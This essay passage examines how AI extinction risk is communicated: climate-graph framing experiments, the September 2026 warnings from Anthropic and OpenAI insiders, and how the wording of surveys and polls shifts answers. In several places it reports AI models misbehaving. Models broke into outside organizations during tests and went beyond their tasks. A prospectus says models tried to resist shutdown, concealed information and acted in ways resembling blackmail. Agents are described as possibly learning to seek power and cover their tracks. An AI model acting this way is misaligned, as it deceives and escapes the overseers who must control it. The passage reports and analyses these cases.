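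The closest evidence on whether people respond more to sudden or gradual change comes from research on climate change. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 people graphs of winters in a fictional town from 1939 to 2019. Some people saw the average temperature each winter, and others saw only whether the town's lake had frozen. The trends in the two kinds of graph were equally strong. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graphs rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for people who saw temperatures. A second experiment, with records from five real lakes, found a similar gap.

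A yes-or-no measure can make slow change much easier to see. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter's average temperature is below 32°F, and that temperature varies around a long-run average with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. If the long-run average rises slowly from 29 to 35, the lake goes from freezing in about 84 percent of winters to about 16 percent. A graph of the temperatures shows a gentle slope through scattered points, while a graph of whether the lake froze shows mostly frozen winters at one end and mostly open water at the other.

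In a third experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 398 people whether a graph contained a sudden change. They had generated every graph with a steady trend, but 73 percent of people who saw the lake data thought there was a sudden change, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. People who thought they saw one also rated the impact of climate change higher. Replacing the emotional wording, "froze" and "did not freeze," with plain temperature labels made a difference only where the trend was unclear.

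Someone warning of gradual disempowerment could use the same method. "This was the first year the tax office couldn't run for a week without its AI" would probably impress people more than a chart of rising AI use. But the climate experiments used records of past winters, whereas most warnings about AI concern the future, and the experiments measured perceived impact rather than support for any policy. The method also works partly by misleading people. The lake graph is accurate, but most viewers come away believing in a jump that didn't happen, and the absence of a jump is central to the claim of gradual disempowerment.

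### Whether to lead with nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should begin with concerns about jobs, children and relationships, and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. For example, a law prompted by chatbots that encourage suicide might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, because separate worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting political cause.

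They also point to internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the British summit that followed it. Searches rose in August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. They concede that searches are a crude measure of public interest, but the timing suggests that the teenager's death may have led more people to look up regulation than the extinction warning did.

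The strategy could fail if legislators respond with age limits or parental controls and decide they have done enough. Trippenbach and colleagues accept this, and say campaigners would have to keep linking each nearer harm to broader rules. Nobody has yet shown that people who join a campaign about jobs or children will later support measures against losing control of AI.

The other objection is about honesty. A campaigner who worries mainly about extinction, but talks to parents only about chatbots, is asking for their support while hiding her main reason. They can't judge that reason or decide whether her remedy suits their own concern. If they find out later, they may wonder what else she left out. Soares made a similar complaint about SB 1047. He thought politicians could tell when what people asked for didn't match what they feared.

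Defenders can answer that all persuasion involves choosing what to stress. A doctor who wants a young patient to stop smoking may mention breathlessness at football before lung cancer, because the patient cares about football. Few people would call that deceitful, since smoking does cause breathlessness and the doctor will discuss cancer as well. Many people who fear extinction also sincerely want to protect children from harmful chatbots. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign in their experiments that hearing about extinction makes people care less about immediate harms, so a speaker can warn about both.

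The comparison with the doctor suggests that starting with nearer harms is fair if the speaker believes they matter and goes on to name the larger fear. Engagious took this approach in its script, raising catastrophic risk in the third of four stages, and people seemed to listen. Leaving out the larger fear is much harder to defend. It also may not be good tactics for someone who wants a halt to superintelligence, since a parent who signs a petition for chatbot age limits has not agreed to a halt.

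## The warnings from inside AI companies in September 2026

While campaigners were testing messages on small groups, a researcher leaving Anthropic posted a warning that drew more than 100 million views within days. Senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI then issued their own warnings. The warnings described different outcomes and dates, but news reports often conflated them.

### From July to November

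In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face that the UN panel later analyzed. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organizations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), some observers pointed out that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. That makes the break-ins weaker evidence about the products customers use, though the models still went beyond their assigned tasks.

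The same month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and cofounders of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. Nolan (2026) reported on September 2, in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that Anthropic had also paused some training.

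Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", that neither company was acting responsibly, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private.

Within about a day, two of Anthropic's research leads backed him in posts quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI, wrote that developers believed their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years. He said more senior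 employees were generally more worried.

On September 9, Paul Christiano joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He thought AI might automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. In the six months after that, he thought, algorithms could improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

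He also worried that companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach them to seek power and cover their tracks. He thought the recent incidents showed that this danger was more than theoretical. If people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) contrasted this with his long-held belief in a relatively gradual takeoff, though he had always pictured that takeoff lasting only a few years.

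In an essay on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He warned that a more capable version of the group of agents behind the Hugging Face break-in could take over the internet within six to twelve months. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that he proposed a three-part plan and committed Anthropic to the first part whatever its rivals did. The columnist Parmy Olson thought he should have gone much further, and in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) she noted his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

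### Extinction as a risk factor

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a prospectus describing the business and its risks. On September 10, journalists at Semafor had wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* (Semafor, 2026) how lawyers would word the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus. They called "we might cause the end of civilization" a "doozy of a risk factor" and tried drafting the section themselves.

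The actual wording of Anthropic's warning to investors became known at the end of September. The company said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models had at times tried to resist shutdown, concealed information and behaved in ways resembling blackmail. Citing Reuters, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Claude maker warns that advanced AI could be a 'catastrophic' threat* that risks filled about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body, compared with 48 for the description of the business.

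When Anthropic's full filing became public in late October, its risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Most of it had little to do with extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation listed alongside human extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that it contained little about risks to people other than investors, and proposed a second prospectus for the public.

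Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding something. The extinction passage therefore shows that Anthropic and its lawyers thought the danger worth disclosing, but not how likely they thought it was, because a lawyer would disclose a one-in-a-thousand risk of ruin as readily as a one-in-ten risk.

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow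 its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The report has so many sources that it is hard to dismiss as one unhappy employee's opinion. But outsiders can't examine unreleased models, so they have to rely on what employees say about how dangerous the models are.

### What each person warned of

The main statements differ more than their shared tone suggests.

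| Source of the warning | Outcome | How likely | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone (what AI builders believe) | "Could" | End of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Above 10% | Within ten years |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" (what AI developers believe) | "Could" | Next few years |
| Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 4%, then 15% | One year, then three years |
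| Amodei | Agents take over the internet | "Could" | Six to twelve months |
| Anthropic's prospectus | "Catastrophic or existential risks" | "Could" | No date |

An internet takeover would be a disaster, but people might well recover from it. The loss of control Christiano described is permanent by definition, though he said only that most people "could" die afterwards. Because these statements describe different outcomes, it makes no sense to average them or to treat the 15 percent as a more pessimistic version of the 10 percent.

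Marks's phrase is the vaguest. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026), the researcher Sebastian Benthall asked what could possibly be similarly bad. A philosopher might answer "permanent disempowerment", since Bostrom's definition counts both that and extinction as existential. Hinton seemed to have something similar in mind when he told the BBC that anyone wondering what it was like not to be the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. But another reader might think of a nuclear war with survivors, or of a surveillance state. Marks could have removed most of the doubt by giving one example.

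Benthall also wanted the danger broken down into a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is, and he treats risk as the product of the three. If AI helps someone design a virus that kills everyone, the immediate hazard is the virus, and he thought it odd that the warnings caused so much alarm about AI and so little about epidemiology. If people could eventually design the virus without AI, AI only brings the date forward. This is a good argument for spending more on pandemic defenses, but it doesn't make AI irrelevant, because a few years' delay might be enough to build those defenses. It also doesn't address Hubinger's main worry, a superintelligence acting on its own.

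### How "could" became a deadline

Coxon was describing what other people believed was possible. Most headlines kept his "could" but changed something else. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) presented the belief as Coxon's own claim and changed "the end of the decade" to 2030. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) put "within a decade" in quotation marks, although Hubinger had spoken of the next ten years and Coxon of the end of the decade, which was only about four years away. Axios opened its story by saying that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", but only Coxon had used that date.

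*Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) narrowed Amodei's range in the same way. ABC News gave his full range, reporting that agents could take over the internet in six months to a year if companies did not spend more time on safeguards. Berkowitz wrote that agents could do it "as soon as six months from now", which is accurate but omits the later end of the range and the condition.

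In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro objected to dates like these (Davila Montenegro, 2026). Predicting extinction by 2030 takes more than predicting dangerous abilities by then, because it also requires that companies deploy those abilities, that safeguards fail and that the result kills everyone, all before the deadline. He pointed out that a trend in test scores can't show that these further steps will happen. He still thought a credible mechanism could justify precautions before anyone had a precise probability.

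He is right that editors should keep the qualifying words and explain whether a number comes from a model or from someone's judgment. But removing every date would be a mistake, because how soon insiders expect trouble is part of what they know and the public doesn't. "Could by 2030" is uninformative mainly because it gives no probability, so it would be true even if the chance were one in a million. Christiano gave two probabilities with two dates, and said they were subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model.

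### Ten percent in a decade

Hubinger's figure is easier to compare with other risks as a yearly rate. If the danger is the same every year, and $h$ is the chance of extinction in any year that humanity reaches, then a 90 percent chance of surviving ten years means

$$(1-h)^{10} = 0.9, \qquad h = 1 - 0.9^{1/10} \approx 0.0105$$

or about 1.05 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be around 4.4 percent. Both figures are minimums, because Hubinger said "more than" 10 percent.

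A constant yearly risk fits his fears poorly. In a follow-up quoted by NDTV, he wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. His yearly risk should therefore start near zero and rise. If it were zero for three years and constant for the next seven, it would be about 1.5 percent a year in that second period. If nearly all the danger comes soon after someone builds a superintelligence, the risk in most years is far from 1 percent.

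In Christiano's estimates, the annual risk rises within three years. A steady 4 percent a year would give a three-year risk of $1 - 0.96^3$, or about 11.5 percent. To reach 15 percent, the risk in the second and third years must average about 5.9 percent a year.

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, researchers can use the 10 percent figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To everyone else, it sounded as if Boeing's head of safety had announced before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

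An aircraft engineer can base an estimate on test flights and worn parts. A researcher's 10 percent may come from not knowing which of two theories is right. Suppose she gives 80 percent credence to a theory on which the risk is 0.5 percent, and 20 percent to one on which it is 50 percent. Her overall figure is

$$0.8 \times 0.005 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.104$$

or about 10 percent, although she thinks the danger is either slight or enormous. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* rightly stressed that Hubinger had given a personal estimate, which is neither a measurement nor a company forecast.

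Still, the public's reaction was not foolish. Most passengers would refuse to board a plane if its safety chief, asked about the chance of a crash, said, "I really don't know, but perhaps one in ten." If more research might show which theory is right, her uncertainty is a reason to do it before takeoff.

### Whether companies could simply stop

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that the researchers were describing a narrow problem as if it were a force of nature. He explained that an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and carries out the answer. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. The agents in the summer's break-ins were unusual because they had hacking tools, models with guardrails removed and few limits on their actions, and ran for long periods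 without supervision. Newport argued that companies could stop building this kind of agent with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue".

Newport guessed that Hubinger had these agents in mind, but Hubinger's follow-up suggests that he didn't. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, whereas Hubinger fears that AI research done by AI will produce a superintelligence. If Newport is right about this, the risk of extinction mostly disappears and an expensive security problem remains. But we can't tell from his description of the July agents what their successors will be able to do.

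Newport's claim about revenue is also doubtful. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that AI which improves itself was central to its plans, and that it would lose to rivals without it. A company may exaggerate to investors, but the effect Anthropic described is far from zero. Some of the features on Newport's list are much easier to give up than others. Few customers need an agent with hacking tools and no guardrails, but many would pay for one that can work alone for days. Benthall liked Newport's category but asked how long an agent must run, and how dangerous its tools must be, to belong in it.

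Newport's proposal is nonetheless one of the most practical in the episode, because companies could bar such agents from connecting to outside systems without first settling the argument about superintelligence. A complete ban on the agents would make it harder to learn what a thief could do with a model after removing its guardrails, since testing the model without them is one way to find out.

### Whether doom sells the product

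Many people took the warnings for advertising. Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and investors may want to own a technology powerful enough to threaten civilization. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, made this argument most carefully in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). He argued that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. Customers may conclude that AI capable of wiping out humanity can also do everyday tasks such as answering email.

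There is good evidence that the warnings were sincere. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, points out that people in the field have written about this danger since the mid-2000s, long before they were selling chatbots. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but accusing that company of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise the value of his stake.

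Serazio allowed that the warnings could be sincere, so their sincerity doesn't refute him. But his argument needs evidence that frightened people buy more AI or pay more for the shares, and nobody seems to have measured this. If talk of extinction attracted investors, one would expect Anthropic to emphasize it in its prospectus, but Mowshowitz thought the company had played the danger down there and tried to sound normal. This is weak evidence against Serazio, because lawyers usually keep the language of a prospectus restrained.

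Other critics suspected that the companies wanted regulation that only large firms could afford. That motive is plausible for some proposals, such as costly licenses, but it doesn't fit Coxon, who wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. Such a ban would hurt the leading companies most. Even proof of the motive wouldn't show whether the danger is real.

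### What people were supposed to do

Emily Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, said a friend on the arts desk of a local newsroom had asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse. Forlini had no answer, and she complained that Coxon hadn't offered one either. He didn't name a project to shut down or a law to pass, and he didn't publish any emails or screenshots. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the resulting fear would lead to terrible policy.

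The complaint is partly unfair. Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban and urged other researchers to demand different conditions before starting the most dangerous training runs. Within four days of Coxon's post, Christiano had asked developers to share evidence about risk and slow down where necessary, and Amodei had published his plan. But nearly all of this was addressed to companies and governments. The Oxford experiment with fearful and hopeful articles suggests that this matters, because support for regulation seemed to depend partly on whether readers believed it would work.

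Forlini's point about evidence is harder to answer. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, which seems to conflict with his claim that neither company was acting responsibly. The two statements are easier to reconcile if, as The Next Web reported, he thought the safety work was real but inadequate under such pressure, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. Screenshots could hardly prove or disprove that. His post was a moral argument from someone with inside experience, and readers who expected a whistleblower's evidence were bound to be disappointed. Forlini herself thought the post might make it easier for other insiders to speak.

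### Why this warning spread

More senior people had given similar warnings before. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" got 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" got about 1 million views in two days. Coxon's post had passed 100 million by September 10. Within about 48 hours of the post, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was working on legislation to pause AI development.

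Journalists offered several explanations. The break-ins had given people a concrete example of AI misbehaving, which fits the focus groups, where participants found the incident more convincing than executives' warnings. Hubinger's quick support made the post hard to dismiss as one man's opinion. Lichtenberg emphasized anger over data centers. Public opinion had turned against the centers in February and March, and in a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey 64 percent of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion.

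The view counts, the polls and the order of events are evidence, but the claim that any of these things caused the post to spread is a guess. The July letter does not fit two of the explanations well. It had more than 1,100 signatures and came out after the OpenAI break-in, when data centers were already unpopular, yet Lichtenberg found that neither it nor any other earlier warning had prompted a comparable political response. Two further guesses are that a resignation makes a better story than a petition, and that "kill us all" is easier to repeat than "deliberately pacing".

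Luck may have mattered a great deal. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it more. A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, and a small early advantage can decide which of two similar posts takes off.

The sociologist Matthew Salganik and two colleagues showed something like this with music in 2006. They let thousands of people download unknown songs from a website that secretly split its users into groups, and each group saw only its own download counts. One of the 48 songs came first in one group and 40th in another. The gap between Sharma's 1 million views and Coxon's 100 million may therefore be weak evidence of which of them made the better case.

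The number of views is also a poor guide to how many people Coxon persuaded. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and can count the same person more than once. Many people who shared the post did so to mock it or call it marketing. In the following weeks, pollsters asked people directly what they thought.

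## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Changing a few words in a question about AI catastrophe can produce very different answers, even from people who build AI. The best-known surveys of AI researchers are those AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the third in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they invited people who had published the year before at any of six leading venues for AI research. They kept the invitation vague to avoid mainly attracting people with strong views about risk, and offered $50 for taking part.

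The survey received responses from 2,778 people, 15 percent of those it reached, compared with about 17 percent in 2022. The survey team looked for signs that people who didn't reply held different opinions and found none that would change the results much, though nobody can fully check the views of people who don't answer.

### Several wordings for one fear

Each researcher saw only some of the questions. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four versions of a terrible outcome.

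| Outcome | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | – | – | 5% | 14.4% |
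| AI that outperforms people at every task has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. If ten people answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70 percent, their median is 5 percent and their mean is 15.8 percent. A skeptic and a campaigner can therefore quote different figures from the same survey and both be accurate.

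Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the broader event. Yet in 2023 the mean estimate for losing control was 3.2 percentage points higher. Different people answered the two questions, but with samples of 661 and 1,321, a gap that size is about 2.7 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake about the Soviet Union.

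Three of the four wordings also join two outcomes with the word "or". A researcher who answers 5 percent may think extinction much more likely than disempowerment, or the reverse. The combination fits Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but a headline that reports a 5 percent chance of extinction leaves out disempowerment. A respondent who expects people to lose their influence gradually while living in comfort also has to decide whether that is "similarly" severe.

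### Seventy years between two similar questions

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

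The two sets of questions differed in other ways too. Before answering about full automation, people asked about occupations had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

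The survey also varied whether researchers supplied a date or a probability. Those who named the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied it was 34 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that a change of wording can move such forecasts by decades. It adds that dates from different forecasting platforms are hard to compare because the platforms define human-level AI differently.

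Changes over time are easier to trust when the wording stays the same, but even then the answers to different questions can disagree. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected machines to do every task moved 13 years earlier. Their answers about extinction or disempowerment hardly changed, but the mean probability they gave to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent. Whether researchers became less worried therefore depends on which of these two questions one reads.

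All these answers are now at least three years old, and newer surveys don't really replace them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined the reasons for the disagreement and found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. A February 2026 survey at the Summit on Existential Security published answers from 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk, who don't represent researchers in general. In March, Kestin and Soares asked a Harvard audience nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. The audience's median answer before the talk was ten times the researchers' median, probably in part because of who chose to attend.

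### Two percent or one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict rare and distant events, found the largest effect of wording. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, estimated various risks and tried to persuade one another. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

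The institute also put the questions to several hundred college graduates. Their median estimate was 2 percent for extinction from AI and 5 percent for extinction from any cause. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, joked in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the researchers might as well have asked random people on the internet.

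They then asked the same people again, this time listing about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and requesting an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. The AI estimate had dropped by a factor of 600,000 from 2 percent, or 1 in 50.

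A percentage scale can inflate estimates of small probabilities. Someone who thinks an event is possible but extremely unlikely may answer 1 percent because it is the smallest whole number above zero, even if she would have said one in a million in another format. People mostly see percentages used for ordinary events such as rain and elections, and odds used for lotteries, so a percentage scale may bring larger probabilities to mind. Careless answers also raise the average, because someone who believes a risk is 0.1 percent can overstate it by 50 points through a misunderstanding but can't understate it by more than a tenth of a point.

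The test can't show how much of the drop came from the format, because the researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time. When they later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. These people may have meant only "as unlikely as anything you can show me". A cleaner experiment would use four groups to test percentages and odds, each with and without examples.

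Examples sometimes improve an answer. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. The example raised her estimate, so giving people examples doesn't always lower their estimates.

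Nobody has a correct figure for extinction, and neither of the college graduates' answers deserves much trust. One in 30 million is an extraordinarily confident estimate for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Anyone who sees even one chance in 1,000 that the experts who say 10 percent are right should estimate at least 1 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times higher than 1 in 30 million. But 2 percent may be little more than a polite way of saying "unlikely". Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had once called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at around 15 percent.

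When Karger gave the interview in 2024, his team had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. Grace and colleagues thought that training in mathematics might protect the researchers they surveyed from so large an effect. But experts' estimates still vary widely. In a survey that titotal describes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

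The deadline in a question can matter as much as the format. For a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25 percent and the skeptical group at 0.1 percent, a 250-fold difference. When the researchers asked about the next 1,000 years and included AI disasters that killed at least half of humanity and made life much worse, the worried group said 40 percent and the skeptics 30 percent. Both groups also thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI was dangerous was about timing.

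### The polls of September 2026

After Coxon's post and the warnings that followed it, several American pollsters asked the public about similar fears. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on Public First's survey for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) came out two days later, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) presented its regular poll with The Economist. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out at the end of the month. The table also includes a poll from before the warnings, described in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), because it asked how likely extinction was.

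| Poll | Date in 2026 | People | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether human extinction because of AI is likely | Likely: 27% |
| Politico | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain: 17%; significant: 20%; moderate: 26% |
| CBS News | Published September 18 | Americans | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
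| Economist/YouGov | September 18–21 | Americans | How serious the risks of AI are | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30 | Adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned: 38%; somewhat: 35%; not so: 14%; not at all: 11% |

"Concerned" produced the largest majority, 73 percent, probably because the word covers both how bad an event would be and how likely it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can honestly say she is somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's question also included two hedges, "could" and "potentially", and asked about a threat to survival, which humanity might overcome.

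"Likely" sets a much higher bar. In ordinary speech it means something like better than even, so The Argument's 27 percent have a very dark view of the future. Politico's "moderate risk" lies somewhere in between, and the share who see a risk depends on which answers are counted. Seventeen percent think the destruction of humanity is almost certain, 37 percent call the risk at least significant, and 63 percent call it at least moderate. The headline used the 63 percent figure, but it would have been just as accurate to report that most Americans did not see a significant risk.

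The polls surveyed different groups at different times, so some of the gap between 27 and 63 percent may reflect a real change in opinion over the summer. To find out how much, a pollster would have to give each wording to a random half of one sample in the same week.

The answers a poll offers also affect which danger seems to worry people more. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own to harm people. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, only 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI harming humanity, while 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do it. Both findings can be true, because people who worry about both dangers still had to pick one in the Quinnipiac poll. People can therefore cite a poll to argue either that the public fears AI itself or that it fears those who would misuse it.

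Even the share of people who say they are "concerned" varies with how the question is asked. In a survey around the start of April, YouGov (2026) gave people a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them tick as many as they liked. Forty-seven percent ticked "concerned" and 54 percent ticked "cautious". A list like this probably misses people who are only slightly concerned, because they don't have to answer yes or no for each feeling.

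### One question over three years

YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are that AI will end the human race, and the share who are concerned has fallen. In April 2023, 19 percent of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 percent, according to YouGov's first report. That November, the total was 43 percent in a sample of 1,989 (YouGov, 2023). A year later it was 36 percent in a YouGov survey of 1,110 people, reported by the trade website MarketingProfs.

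By 2026 concern had reached 61 percent among liberals, well above their 2023 level, while conservatives were at 44 percent, about the same as in 2023. Comparing only 2023 and 2026 misses the fall in between. Concern dropped while AI was improving quickly, so it doesn't simply follow what AI can do. It may follow the news, since the 2023 peak came soon after the launch of ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause.

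YouGov's comparison can't show whether the September warnings caused the rise among liberals. It covers three years, so whether the 2026 interviews took place before or after Coxon's post, the effect of one week can't be separated from everything else that happened. Quinnipiac's comparison covers a shorter period. At the end of September, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This is some evidence that the warnings didn't change people's general opinion of AI, though their fear of extinction may still have grown.

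A small change of wording can also make survey results hard to compare. In a different YouGov survey, 41 percent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so on a strict reading at least as many people should worry about technology in general as about AI. Yet the figure was lower than the one for AI among either liberals or conservatives in 2026. The surveys may have been months apart, but the pattern resembles the researchers' answers about losing control, where a more specific danger also seemed more likely.

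### Concern and priority

Fear of extinction has had little effect on which issues voters say matter most to them. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-five percent of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two. By subtraction, only about 2 percent both thought extinction was likely and ranked AI in their top two, so most of the people who ranked it there must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

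Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change fast. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little idea of how much voters would punish Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. He may be right, but some of those voters may also have said "likely" without really believing it, because a poll is an easy place to express a general dislike of AI. The question about top issues is harder to answer that way, since naming AI means leaving out something else, such as prices or health care. The poll also came before the September warnings, so AI may rank higher now.

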